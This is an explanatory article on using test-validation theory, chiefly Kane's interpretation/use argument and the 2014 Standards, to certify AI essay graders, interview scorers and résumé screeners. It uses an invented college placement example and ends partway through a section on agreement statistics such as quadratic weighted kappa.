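# Using test validation methods to certify AI systems that grade, screen and rate people

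## What test validation is and why it applies to AI that judges people

Test validation is the process of checking whether evidence supports what a score is taken to mean about a person and how it is used. Psychologists and education researchers developed it over roughly a century for school examinations, aptitude tests, professional licensing and hiring. Three US professional bodies, the American Psychological Association (APA), the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), jointly publish the agreed method in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (the Standards). Under the current method, anyone who wants to use a score writes down what it supposedly means and what it justifies, as a chain of inferences from the person's performance to the final action, and then looks for evidence for and against each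 inference.

AI systems now grade essays, rate recorded job interviews and sort résumés. An AI judge is any AI system that outputs a score, rank or verdict about a person. Test makers have long had to ask what people can justifiably conclude about a person from a score, and what they can justifiably do as a result. A college or employer that relies on an AI judge faces the same question.

### Three AI judges as tests

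The Standards define a test as a procedure that samples someone's behaviour in a specified domain and scores the sample by a standardised process. The definition does not require a question paper or a human marker.

A hypothetical college uses a language model to place new students in writing courses. Each student writes a short essay. The model compares it with a rubric, a written description of what a response looks like at each score level, and returns a number from 1 to 6. Students who get 4 or above enter the credit-bearing writing course, and the rest take a preparatory course first. In this example, the essay is the behaviour, the number is the score, and the placement is the decision.

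An interview scorer works the same way. In another invented example, a retail chain has applicants for a manager's job answer five questions on video. Software transcribes the answers, a model rates each one from 1 to 5 for "customer focus", and the chain invites the top fifth of applicants to meet a person.

A résumé screener fits less neatly. Imagine a firm whose model gives each of 900 résumés a match score from 0 to 100, and whose recruiters open only the top 60 (again, invented figures). Each résumé is the applicant's own account of past behaviour, and no two applicants responded to the same task. But the recruiters still treat a higher score as more of some quality in the person, even if the vendor would probably call the product a search or matching tool, and the other 840 applicants lose their chance because of their scores. The screener therefore still needs validation, and the lack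 of a common task, if anything, makes the inference from score to person harder to defend.

Test validation theory applies to an AI judge even when the AI is only a rater and not the whole test. In the college's case, the test is the prompt, the time limit, the rubric, the model and the cut score together, and the model replaces only the teacher who would have marked the essay. Evidence from years of human marking therefore doesn't automatically carry over to the same essays when a machine marks them. In *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet*, Burstein and LaFlair (2024) connect validation theory and AI directly. Writing from Duolingo, a company that sells a language test, they point out that the 2014 Standards already recommended practices for early uses of AI in scoring written and spoken answers.

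### Construct, reliability and validity

A construct is the quality of the person that a score should reflect, such as writing ability. It can't be observed directly, so test makers define it by describing the kinds of performance that demonstrate it, and that definition determines what counts as error. When researchers at Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large US test maker, defined quantitative reasoning, they restricted it to problems whose methods the student had not learned in class. A student who does well because of a taught method has therefore benefited from something irrelevant to that construct, although a test of mathematics achievement would be meant to measure the same advantage. The college must similarly decide whether grammar is part of what it wants to measure, and "match" in the résumé case may have no definition at all.

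Reliability is the consistency of scores over repeated measurements. Classical test theory, the oldest mathematical treatment, splits an observed score X into a true score T and an error E, so that X = T + E. The true score is only the average a person would get over many repetitions. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores, Var(T)/Var(X). The standard error of measurement, which is the typical size of E, equals the standard deviation of the scores times the square root of one minus the reliability. If the college's scores had a standard deviation of 1 point and a reliability of 0.75 (invented figures), the standard error would be 1 × √0.25, or half a point. A band of two standard errors on either side of a score of 4 would run from 3 to 5, so it would still be unclear which side of the cut the student belongs on.

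An automated scorer can easily achieve high reliability if reliability is measured only by rescoring the same essay. A program that counts the words in an essay returns the same number every time, and a language model with fixed settings may come close to that. This consistency doesn't show that the number reflects writing ability.

The 2014 Standards define validity as how strongly theory and evidence back particular interpretations of the scores for particular uses. The common phrase "a valid test" is therefore misleading, because the Standards say to evaluate those interpretations, not the test itself. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends this definition by pointing to how tests are designed. Everyone in the field agrees that a test's purpose should shape how it is built. A placement test needs to be most precise near the cut score. A test that compares school systems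 has to be fair to each system's curriculum. A problem about the weight of snow on a roof may suit a classroom in Colorado but introduce bias into a test that pupils in Florida also take. Shepard reasons that if purpose governs the design, it would be strange to ignore purpose when judging whether the design worked.

US courts pushed the field in the same direction. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), as Shepard recounts, the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that used intelligence tests to choose staff for better jobs. The tests disproportionately shut out Black workers, and the company had no evidence that they related to job performance. A year later, in *Larry P. v. Riles*, a federal court in California stopped schools from using IQ tests to place Black children in classes for the "educable mentally retarded", as the category was then called. Shepard comments that the test might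 have been a valid measure of intelligence in some other setting, but it was not valid for deciding whether a child could benefit from regular lessons.

So calling an AI grader "validated" is incomplete without saying for what use. The college's scores might be good enough for placement but useless for awarding a writing prize, where the differences that matter are all between 5 and 6. Some theorists would reserve the word "validity" for the measurement and evaluate the use under another name, but they still think someone should evaluate it.

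### From correlation to argument

For the first half of the twentieth century, validating a test mostly meant correlating its scores with a criterion, an outcome the test ought to predict. ETS's second research bulletin, published in 1948, was about predicting first-year grades at one college. This method works when a good criterion exists, but often there is none, or the criterion is itself a doubtful measurement. Grades, for example, also reflect attendance and teachers' leniency, so they would need validating too. A study that reports how often a language model agrees with human graders has the same weakness, because it uses the human marks as its criterion.

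In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that when a quality has no adequate criterion, researchers should derive predictions from a theory of the quality and check whether test scores fit them. They called this construct validity. For some time, testers treated it as one type of validity among several and chose the type to suit the test. They used expert review of the content for school achievement tests and correlations with job performance for hiring tests. The drawback was that a test maker could supply only the type of evidence that was easiest to get.

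In a 1989 handbook chapter, Samuel Messick of ETS unified the separate types of validity, at least in theory. Messick argued that validity is a single judgement about what scores mean and whether they justify the actions people base on them, and that every kind of evidence bears on it. Messick also popularised names for two ways a score can go wrong. Construct underrepresentation occurs when the test leaves out part of the construct, as a placement essay does if the course is mainly about revising drafts. Construct-irrelevant variance is differences in scores produced by something other than the construct, such as typing speed.

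The unified view was hard to act on. If all evidence is relevant, a testing programme with a limited budget cannot tell what to study first or when to stop. Shepard accepts the broad definition of validity but calls Messick's four-cell matrix of its aspects a mistake, because it separated things that belong together. Shepard also credits Michael Kane with answering the complaint that the whole idea was impractical.

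Kane proposed treating a score interpretation as an argument and using that argument to decide what research is needed. A 1992 article introduced the idea, and a 2006 chapter in the handbook *Educational Measurement* developed it for different kinds of interpretation. Most people now cite the version in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013). There, Kane also replaced the term "interpretive argument" with "interpretation/use argument" so that nobody would overlook how scores are used.

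### Kane's two steps and four inferences

Brennan (2013), in *Commentary on "Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores"*, boils the approach down to two steps: specify the claims, then evaluate them. The product of the first step is the interpretation/use argument, a written statement of what a score supposedly means and justifies, set out as a chain of inferences with their assumptions. The product of the second is the validity argument, which weighs that statement against the evidence for and against each assumption. Four inferences usually make up the chain. For a student at the invented college they look like this:

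1. The scoring inference goes from what a person did to the score for it. The model gives the student's essay a 4, and the essay does fit the rubric's description of a 4.
2. The generalization inference goes from this score to the score the person would get over all comparable tasks and scorings. The student would also average about 4 over other prompts of the same kind and other runs of the model.
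3. The extrapolation inference goes from test performance to performance outside the test. A student who averages 4 on short timed essays can also write the longer, researched papers that the course requires.
4. The decision inference goes from the score to an action. Since students at this level can do the work, the college should put this student in the credit-bearing course and not in the preparatory one.

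The chain fails if any link fails, however strong the others are. For example, the model might agree with expert graders on nearly every essay, but the placements would still have no support if timed essays were a poor guide to how well students write researched papers.

Kane also requires more evidence for larger claims. A vendor who promises only that the model applies the rubric as trained teachers would needs to support little beyond the scoring inference. A college that then uses the scores to place students must support all four inferences, whatever the vendor promised. This is probably the most useful feature of the approach for anyone buying an AI judge, because it shows where the buyer's use goes further than the seller's evidence.

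A weakness of this approach is that the people who write an interpretation/use argument are usually the people who want to use the score, and they can leave out an awkward assumption or state it so weakly that it can't fail. Kane proposed splitting the work into two stages to address this. During development, the test's makers understandably look for support and fix what doesn't work. During appraisal, somebody seriously tries to refute the argument. Whether anyone really tries depends on who does the appraisal and who pays them. Brennan thought in 2013 that no other approach then available gave better grounds for optimism about validation.

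Kane drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin to describe the parts of a single inference. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Toulmin studied how people defend claims in courtrooms and everyday disputes, where a conclusion rarely follows with certainty. The data are the facts one starts from, and the claim is what one concludes. The warrant is the general rule that permits the step from data to claim, and the backing is the support for that rule. A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the rule would not hold. Toulmin's own example is about a man named Harry, and the right-hand column applies the scheme to the college's extrapolation inference.

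| Part | Toulmin's example | The college (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Harry was born in Bermuda | The student averages about 4 on timed placement essays |
| Claim | Harry is, presumably, a British subject | The student can probably write the papers the course requires |
| Warrant | People born in Bermuda are generally British subjects | Students who average 4 or more generally write adequate course papers |
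| Backing | The nationality statutes | A study comparing placement scores with later course papers |
| Rebuttal | Both of Harry's parents were foreigners | The student memorised a template that suits short essays only |

The claim of each inference becomes the data for the next, linking four small arguments into one long one. In practice, the warrant and the rebuttal matter most. People who report results for an AI system tend to give the data and the claim ("it matches experts, so it can grade") but leave the warrant unstated and therefore untested. Each rebuttal points to a study that would test it. For example, finding out whether template essays fool the grader requires writing some and submitting them.

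### Five sources of evidence

Kane's scheme organises the claims, and the Standards distinguish five sources of evidence for them. The sources are no longer separate types of validity, and a single study can draw on several of them.

- Evidence from test content concerns whether the tasks and the rubric cover the construct. Writing teachers could compare the placement prompt with what the course actually assigns.
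- Evidence from response processes concerns whether people produce their answers in the way the interpretation assumes, by composing an argument, say, and not by reciting one. The Standards extend this to whoever judges the answers, so that the process behind the rating also needs to fit the construct. For an AI judge that extension may matter more than the original idea.
- Evidence from internal structure concerns how the parts of a score relate to one another. If the model reports separate marks for organisation, evidence and grammar, and the three hardly ever differ, then the college has one mark under three names.
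- Evidence from relations to other variables includes the old correlation with a criterion, such as later course grades. It also includes correlations that ought to be low: placement scores shouldn't follow typing speed closely.
- Evidence from consequences concerns what happens when people use the scores. The college assumes that weaker writers gain from the preparatory course. If they merely lose a semester, the case for the placement decision collapses even with perfect scoring. The California schools made an assumption of the same form about their special classes.

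Reliability and fairness have chapters of their own in the 2014 edition, next to the one on validity.

### The 2014 Standards and their revision

The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which anyone can download from AERA, APA and NCME's *Open Access files*, says little about automated scoring. Under the one standard that addresses it directly, test developers who use algorithms to score complex answers should document what answers look like at each score level, along with the theoretical and empirical grounds for using the algorithm. This requirement is sensible but limited for a language model, because its maker may replace it several times a year and the grounds for a given score are hard to state.

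The *Standards* are being revised. In its call for committee nominations, AERA (2023) listed AI among the broad themes that members had raised in a survey that year, and AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) named the people chosen. Zahner, Steedle and colleagues report in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* that NCME members also wanted the new edition to address AI, machine learning and automation. These are members' wishes and don't show what the committee decided. The committee has since described its proposed changes at joint sessions with NCME. AERA's session on the operations chapters covered scoring and documentation, where rules on AI judges would naturally belong, but its public description doesn't mention AI.

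NCME's *President's Message* (2026) for June reported that the revision of the Standards was still on track for public comment in early fall. It is unclear whether a draft has appeared. In mid-October APA (2026) was using its comment portal for a resolution on child maltreatment and listed no draft of the Standards there, but this is weak evidence because the three bodies could gather comments elsewhere. NCME's *President's Message* (2026) for October listed the revision as one of four strands of the council's work on AI, along with a new task force on responsible AI. It also called for clear assessment claims, strong evidence and human accountability for consequential decisions. It is not yet known what the new edition will require of an AI judge, so the 2014 text is the one to work from.

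### Evaluation, audit and certificate

People who work on AI already use the word validation in other senses. In machine learning, a validation set is data that developers hold back while they tune a model. In engineering, validation means confirming that a product meets the requirements of its intended use. This is closer to the testing sense, but it doesn't establish what a score about a person means. The engineering sense appears in the phrase "test, evaluation, verification, and validation". In August 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, released a draft framework for this work. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to build assessments of AI systems around their own objectives.

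Work like that produces an evaluation, which is a report of how a system performed on chosen tasks. For the college, an evaluation might find that the model gave the same score as a human grader on 70% of 500 essays (invented figures). That result describes the system under those conditions, but it doesn't show which uses, if any, 70% agreement is good enough for.

An audit compares a system, or the organisation that runs it, with criteria set in advance. An outside auditor might recompute the 70%, check that the 500 essays came from the college's own students, and confirm that staff review the appeals they promised to review. An organisation can honestly pass an audit if the criteria omit the weakest part of its argument. If the college asked its auditor to check only agreement and record-keeping, the auditor would not examine whether timed essays predict course papers.

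A certificate is a reviewer's time-limited finding that the evidence supports using a named version of a system for a named purpose and population. It is based on evaluations and perhaps audits, but the reviewer must also judge whether the evidence for each link is good enough for that use, which neither evaluations nor audits do. The college's certificate might cover version 2.1 of the grader, for placing first-year students into one course, until June 2028 (these details are invented). It would not cover version 2.2 or a later decision to use the same scores to award scholarships.

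## Writing down what the AI's score is claimed to mean and decide

Anyone applying for a certificate for an AI judge writes the interpretation/use argument before running any study. Without such an argument, according to Kane's *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990), testers had detailed instructions for carrying out each kind of study but little guidance on which studies to carry out. Kane compared them to a pilot who is making excellent time but has lost the radio and compass. AI vendors can easily end up in the same position. A vendor with thousands of teacher-marked essays can compute the AI's agreement with the teachers in an afternoon, and will probably do so whether or not that agreement was in doubt.

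### Seven choices

The college that places new students with a language model has to settle the construct, the population, the tasks, the conditions, the system version, the decision and who answers for what. (The college, its grader and every figure given for them are invented.)

"Writing ability" is too vague a name for the construct, and writing scholars haven't agreed on a replacement. Lederman (2018), in *Writing Assessment Validity*, asked how well Kane's approach suits college writing, given how elusively current theory describes writing. The college still has to choose a definition. Duolingo's English test offers an example of a usable one. Burstein, LaFlair and colleagues (2024) explain in *Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality* that specialists divided academic reading into two kinds and designed questions for each. One is searching a text for specific information or its general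 idea, and the other is understanding its main points and how they connect. The college might define its construct as the ability to take a position on an unfamiliar question and support it in clear, organised prose, with grammar counting only where errors obscure the meaning. That definition leaves out finding sources and revising drafts, which matters later because the course requires both.

The population is all first-year students at the college, including those who learned English as adults and those who dictate because they can't type. Evidence from the vendor's earlier customers, for example about high-school pupils in another state, may not apply to these students. The size of a language model's training data doesn't solve this problem. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025), in *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*,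 warn that such data typically don't represent the cultural diversity of test takers.

Each student has 40 minutes to write one essay on a prompt from a pool of 12, using a campus computer with staff present and no writing software. Changing these details changes what the score can mean. One Duolingo task gives people 30 seconds to prepare and five minutes to write. Duolingo describes this as spontaneous writing, and a 40-minute essay supports a different claim. Using a computer can also affect what the score means. Shepard would leave the price of computers out of a validity study, but would include the possibility that an unfamiliar interface hides how well a student writes.

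The applicant should identify the system version by more than its product name. According to Casabianca and colleagues, a language model's scores depend on the wording of its instructions, any scored examples they contain, fine-tuning (further training for the task) and settings such as temperature, which affects how much the output varies. The applicant should record all of these, along with the reasons for choosing the model. If the grader averages two runs, the record should also include the rounding rule, which determines whether a 3.5 becomes a 4. Casabianca and colleagues ask for more evidence for language models than for older scoring engines, which predicted human ratings by combining features that experts had chosen to match the rubric. A language model given just a rubric and an essay has no explicit connection to human ratings unless someone fine-tunes it on them.

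The decision is each student's placement, with a cutoff score of 4. The college should also write down what it will not use the scores for, such as awarding scholarships or advising students on which degree to choose.

The last choice is who answers for each link, which is easy to skip when the vendor and the user are different organisations. A sensible rule is that whoever controls something answers for the assumptions about it. The vendor controls the model's instructions and settings, so it answers for how the model applies the rubric. The college answers for the assumptions about the course and the cut score because it controls both. A third company may have trained the underlying model, and Casabianca and colleagues note that users often know little about a model they didn't build. If neither the vendor nor the college can find out when that company changes the model, nobody can answer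 for one of the argument's assumptions, and the applicant should say so.

### The college's argument in full

In *Reflections on a framework for validation*, Shaw and Crisp (2015) describe a working format they developed for Cambridge's international school examinations. Each inference has a warrant and a question to answer with evidence. The table below keeps the warrants and replaces each question with two assumptions and a possible rebuttal. The overall claim is that a score of 4 or above from version 2.1 of the grader shows that a first-year student writes well enough for the credit-bearing course and justifies placing the student there.

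| Inference | Warrant | Assumptions | Possible rebuttal | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Version 2.1 gives an essay the score that the rubric calls for | The rubric describes what the course's teachers count as good writing. The model's scores depend on those qualities, whichever group the student belongs to | The model rewards length, whatever the essay argues | College for the rubric, vendor for the model |
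| Generalization | A student's score is close to the average the student would get over all comparable prompts and scorings | The 12 prompts are about equally hard. The model gives nearly the same score when it marks an essay again | The student happened to know a lot about that day's topic | College for the prompts, vendor for the model |
| Extrapolation | Students who average 4 or more on these essays can usually write adequate course papers | Course papers depend heavily on the skills that a timed essay requires. Students write the essay without help | Students fail course papers mostly because they can't find sources or revise | College |
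| Decision | Students at 4 or above do better if they start in the credit-bearing course, and the others do better if they start in the preparatory course | The preparatory course teaches what weaker writers lack. Stronger writers would gain little from it | Students who score 3 would have passed the credit-bearing course and lose a semester | College |

The two assumptions in the last row come from Kane's worked example, which was also about college placement. In it, an algebra test is used to place students in either calculus or a remedial algebra course. As Shepard summarises it, the argument depends on the assumptions that calculus uses the algebra skills, that the test represents those skills well, that the remedial course teaches them, and that high scorers would not do better in calculus if they took the remedial course first. The last assumption is easy to miss, but if everyone gains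 from the remedial course, the scores give no reason to send only some students there.

Colleges can't assume that a preparatory course benefits students. In *Assessing Developmental Assessment* (2011), Hughes and Scott-Clayton put the direct cost of placement testing in the United States at about $5 a student, a small part of the total cost, and called the ultimate benefits of remedial assessment and placement unclear. *Validity Argument for Assessment Development* (*Canadian Journal of Education*, 2018) cites research suggesting that mathematics placement tests may put close to 25% of students into the wrong remedial course. Both papers predate grading by large language models, and a better grader might misplace a smaller share of students.

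### The same scores for feedback and for hiring

Kane's rule that more ambitious claims need more evidence also saves work, because modest claims don't need some kinds of evidence. Suppose the college also lets students submit practice drafts to the grader. A wrong score now does little harm, since the student can revise and resubmit or ask a teacher. There is no cut score to defend, and the college needn't show that the scores predict course papers. But it now claims that students who follow the feedback write better, and the placement study didn't provide evidence of that. If the grader reports separate marks for organisation and evidence, each mark also has to be reliable enough to tell a student what to work on. Shepard makes the same point about any test that guides teaching. The college therefore needs less evidence overall for feedback than for placement, but some of it has to be new.

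Now suppose a local insurer asks graduates for their placement scores and interviews only those with a 5 or 6 for jobs handling claims. Almost all of the validation has to be redone, because the construct is now the writing that claims handlers do, and the population is adult job applicants, some of whom wrote their essays years ago. The insurer also has to show that the scores relate to job performance and that turning away everyone with a 4 is justified. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court said that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". Some of the evidence on scoring and consistency would carry over, but the college's comparison with course papers would be of little use.

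Chapelle and Voss (2021), in their *Introduction to Validity Argument in Language Testing and Assessment*, draw a similar contrast between a teacher, who wants to claim that a classroom test covers what the class learned, and the publisher of a job-readiness test, who has to claim that it helps employers decide. Neither test should have to meet the other's criteria. The method still transfers to hiring. According to HumRRO, a US research organisation, its scientists who published a roadmap for validity arguments about automated scoring consider the approach well suited to AI tools in the workforce too.

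### Longer chains

Four inferences are enough for the college, but some testers use more. Carol Chapelle and colleagues published the best-known longer chain in 2008 for the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), which universities use in admissions. Its six links are domain definition, evaluation, generalization, explanation, extrapolation and utilization. As Burstein and LaFlair describe them, domain definition is the assumption that the test's tasks call on abilities people need in the setting of interest. Evaluation is another name for scoring, and explanation attributes performance to the construct. Utilization is the assumption that scores are meaningful to their users and have good effects on teaching and learning.

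Utilization overlaps with the decision inference, so only domain definition and explanation are new. The college's table includes them only as assumptions in other rows. With a separate link for domain definition, the college would have had to compare its prompts with the course's assignments at the outset, and would have noticed earlier that the essay involves no research or revision. Explanation is probably the more valuable addition for an AI judge, since a model's scores can agree with teachers' scores but depend on something other than what the teachers value. The extra links take more work, though. *Validity argument for language assessment* (Chapelle, 2012) reports that the TOEFL team worked out which research was essential by examining the inferences one by one. An applicant could get the same benefit from four links if the assumptions under each were explicit enough.

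Duolingo has gone further by trying to connect the six links to standards for responsible AI, meaning practices that limit the harm AI can do. Its English test, which universities also use for admission, relies on AI to write questions, score writing and speech, and flag plagiarism. Burstein and colleagues set out four standards, which cover validity and reliability; fairness; privacy and security; and accountability and transparency. They checked these against NIST's framework for managing AI risk. Each standard has goals and subgoals, some of which they connect to links in the chain. For example, the subgoal of describing the English that the test should cover supports domain definition.

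This gives a developer categories for its work, but the boundaries between them are fairly loose. Burstein and colleagues place the evaluation of the scoring system's accuracy under explanation, while Burstein and LaFlair place agreement between machine and human scores under scoring. They also count detecting cheating as evidence for utilization, although it seems just as relevant to whether the score reflects the person's own ability. And a subgoal to evaluate accuracy doesn't set a minimum level of accuracy.

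Some concerns don't fit the chain. Burstein and LaFlair separate direct harms, which damage the meaning or use of scores, from indirect harms, such as the energy that large models consume. Burstein and colleagues admit that it isn't clear how the classical chain would handle carbon emissions or training test developers to use AI. An applicant would do better to list these concerns separately from the chain, because a score can be accurate even if producing it takes a lot of electricity.

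### Should one certificate cover both meaning and use?

Gregory Cizek, a professor of educational measurement, thinks the whole arrangement combines two incompatible tasks. *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (Cizek, 2015) separates what scores mean from whether anyone should use them for a given purpose. Evidence that a biology test covers the syllabus well doesn't show that a state should withhold diplomas from pupils who fail it, and a finding that the diploma rule kept more pupils in school wouldn't show that the test covers biology. Cizek would keep the word "validity" for meaning and have test users justify each use separately. That justification would require good evidence on meaning, as well as evidence on the use's consequences, costs, alternatives and fairness.

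Kane accepts the distinction but keeps both parts in one argument. In 1990 he wrote that justifying an action requires further inferences and assumptions, including some about how much people value the possible outcomes. In a 2009 passage that Cizek quotes, Kane agreed that the field could put questions of use under another heading, but warned that it would then have to rewrite much of its standard advice. Cizek replies that the field should rewrite it, just as astronomers had to revise their textbooks after Copernicus.

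Shepard also objects that even the evidence for what a score means depends on how the score will be used. For example, a researcher who checks a test against a curriculum has to know which curriculum, and that depends on what the scores are for. Cizek doesn't really avoid this objection, and also concedes that a test's consequences can sometimes show what its scores measure. In an experiment that the psychologist Robert Guion described, men packed golf balls more slowly than women because the assembly line was too close for their longer arms. Their higher failure rate revealed that the score partly reflected arm length. Evaluators of AI judges may often depend on this kind of evidence, because they can't easily inspect what a model responds to.

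Much of the dispute is about terminology. But Cizek also complains that nobody has ever produced a single judgement that integrates evidence on meaning and use, and this matters for certification because a certificate would have to be such a judgement. Shepard answers that the evidence exists as programmes of research rather than as one publication, but that doesn't help a reviewer who has to sign a certificate. Kane's chain makes the task more manageable because every link must hold by itself, so the reviewer never has to trade accurate scores against harmful placements. Cizek likewise insists that strong evidence on one question can't make up for weak evidence on the other.

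Cizek's view would lead to two certificates. The vendor could hold one for the claim that a 4 indicates a certain level of writing, and each college would need another for its placements. This suits a vendor with fifty customers, but buyers would be tempted to assume the first certificate also covers placement. On Kane's view, the college applies for one certificate covering every inference up to the placement decision and uses the vendor's evidence for the early ones. That seems safer, and the reviewer can still record the findings on meaning and use separately.

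### Does the ability have to cause the score?

The psychologist Denny Borsboom objects to the idea of validity as a well-supported argument. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the scores, so correlation isn't enough. An AI grader, for example, might respond to phrases taught at well-funded schools, whose pupils also tend to write better for other reasons. Its scores would correlate with writing ability and might predict performance on course papers, but the grader would not be measuring writing ability, because the schooling would be producing both the scores and the ability.

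Kane's approach requires evidence of a cause only when the interpretation includes one. Kane lists several kinds of conclusions people draw from scores, including predictions of future performance and explanations of behaviour. If the college claims only that students with a 4 usually write adequate papers, it is making a prediction, which can be true even if there is no single writing ability. Kane has also resisted the demand for causal theories because causal inference is difficult. Borsboom's side can fairly reply that a cause may still be relevant when it is hard to establish.

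Borsboom's point is more useful to someone certifying an AI judge than Kane's reply suggests. A prediction that works for the wrong reason may stop working once students learn which phrases raise the score. The scoring row of the college's table therefore states the assumption that the scores depend on the qualities in the rubric, not merely that they agree with teachers' marks.

The causal definition, though, covers too little to be the basis for a whole certificate. Borsboom and colleagues acknowledge, in a passage that Shepard quotes, that calling a test valid in their sense doesn't mean claiming that it is reliable, predicts adequately or is free of bias. A certificate based on their definition would state that writing ability is real and affects the scores, and the college would need other documents for everything else. The definition also doesn't specify how large the effect must be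 or how it must come about. If good writers tend to write more, a program that counts words could satisfy it. Borsboom and colleagues want a theory of how people produce their answers, which would presumably exclude word counting, but the definition alone doesn't exclude it. Shepard objects that the public takes "valid" to mean fit for its purpose, and a college reading a certificate would probably do the same.

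### How the written claim goes wrong

The most common fault is probably vagueness. A vendor might write that its system "evaluates communication skills to support better placement" (an invented example). No result could refute that claim, because it doesn't specify a population, a score level or what counts as better placement. Under the argument-based approach, Kane treats interpretations and uses that are not well defined as not valid. Even careful authors can be unclear. Shaw and Crisp had used the term "test competence" for a student's ability across everything in a syllabus, but changed it to "syllabus competence" after evaluators new to the framework misunderstood it. An applicant can find such problems with little effort by asking a colleague to read the draft and say what result would refute each warrant.

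An applicant who expects a strict review may make the opposite mistake and narrow the claim until it can hardly fail. Suppose the vendor promises only that its scores fall within one point of a teacher's on 85% of essays. If teachers gave 450 of 500 essays a 2, 3 or 4 (invented figures), a program that gave every essay a 3 would be within one point on 90% of them without reading any, and would place no student in the credit-bearing course. A narrow claim can also be reasonable for one party and inadequate for another. In the version of the Cambridge framework that Shaw and Crisp used in 2009, the warrant for the decision link was only that appropriate uses of the grades are clear. That may be enough for an examination board that admits nobody, but a college that places students has to show that the placements work. A reviewer can catch a claim that is too narrow by supposing that every warrant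 is true and asking whether the decision would then be justified.

Finally, people may start using the scores for something the certificate doesn't cover. *Validity Argument for Assessment Development* describes how a weak score on a mathematics placement test can become a reason to refuse admission when a programme has more applicants than places. At the invented college, a scholarship committee might ask for the essay scores because they are already in the database, or a dean might raise the cut to 5 when the credit-bearing course is full. In either case, the original argument would no longer describe how the college uses the scores, even though the grader is the same.

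O'Leary, Hattie and Griffin argue in *Actual Interpretations and Use of Scores as Aspects of Validity* that test developers can't reasonably foresee every misuse but can study how the intended users read score reports. Validation usually examines the interpretation the developer intended, but research has repeatedly found that users have trouble understanding reports that way. The college could show its advisers a few sample reports before the first term and ask what they would tell each student. If several would steer a student with a 2 away from a degree in history, the college should rewrite the report before it places any students.

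## Checking AI scores against human ratings

The first warrant in the college's argument is that version 2.1 of the grader gives an essay the score the rubric calls for. Nobody can look that score up, and the closest substitute is the score trained people give the same essay with the same rubric. Studies of automated scoring therefore nearly always compare machine scores with human ratings. A close match is weak evidence if the human ratings are poor. Even if they are good, a match doesn't show what in the essay the machine responded to, which takes different tests.

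### What the human ratings have to show first

Careless errors by raters have little lasting effect on a scoring engine that learns to predict human ratings, as older engines do. Uto (2026) explains in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* that a model trained to minimise squared error in effect learns the average score that many raters would give, and errors that differ from rater to rater cancel out in that average.

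Faults that raters share don't cancel out. The guest editorial *Rater effects* describes illusory halo, in which a rater's general impression of a performance affects the marks for every criterion, even unrelated ones. It also describes raters who become harsher or more lenient depending on the person's group, the criterion or the type of task. Suppose most of the college's teachers mark down essays with foreign turns of phrase, although the rubric counts grammar only where errors obscure the meaning. An engine trained on their marks would learn to do the same, and this would count as accuracy when its marks were compared with theirs.

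A language model that receives only a rubric and an essay has learned neither these teachers' faults nor their skills. Casabianca and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on generative AI, describe a chain of evidence linking a trained engine's scores to human ratings. If the ratings are sound and the engine predicts them well, some of the evidence for the ratings also supports the engine's scores. A prompted model has no such chain, so comparing its scores with human ratings matters more, because the comparison is the only connection between those scores and anyone's trained reading of the rubric.

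Human raters' scores need evidence of accuracy and reliability before anyone uses them as a standard. Casabianca and colleagues describe a practice in which raters train on sample responses with notes explaining each score, then have to pass a test before they start. During scoring, supervisors mix in responses that experts have already scored, to check that each rater is still accurate. Two raters also score some of the responses independently, and the programme decides beforehand how many of these it needs. The correlation between the two sets of scores estimates the reliability of a single rating. If the second rater can see the first rater's score, the ratings may not be independent and the correlation will be too high.

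Raters' standards can also shift from one year to the next. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes a check in which a new group of raters rescores a sample of old responses. The programme then adjusts its scores by the difference between the two groups, called drift. This only makes the groups comparable, whichever one scored better, so a programme could consistently apply a bad standard. AI scoring needs the same attention, and Welch, Dunbar and Vo (2026), in *Evaluating the role of AI in writing assessment development*, call for documenting and monitoring AI scoring for quality control.

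Human raters, like machines, can also be consistent about the wrong thing. As Christodoulou and Wheadon point out in *The black box of AI assessment* (2026), markers of a ten-word spelling test would all agree, but the score would show little about how well a pupil writes. The college's teachers might have based their scores on something just as easy to see, such as the number of paragraphs. A reviewer should therefore read some of the essays at each score level before looking at any statistics.

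### Exact agreement and quadratic weighted kappa

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the percentage of essays to which the human and the machine give the same score. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) also accounts for how far apart the differing scores are and how much agreement would occur by chance. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* (2024) lists both among the measures for evaluating its automated scoring. The table below shows invented results for 100 essays scored from 1 to 3.

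| | Machine gave 1 | Machine gave 2 | Machine gave 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human gave 1 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Human gave 2 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 40 |
| Human gave 3 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 25 | 50 | 25 | 100 |

The scores match on 20 + 30 + 20 essays, so exact agreement is 70%. The formula for QWK is

QWK = 1 − Σ(i − j)²O<sub>ij</sub> / Σ(i − j)²E<sub>ij</sub>

where O<sub>ij</sub> is the number of essays that got i from the human and j from the machine. E<sub>ij</sub> is the number that would fall in the same cell if the two sets of scores were unrelated, which is the row total times the column total divided by 100. Squaring the difference means that a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

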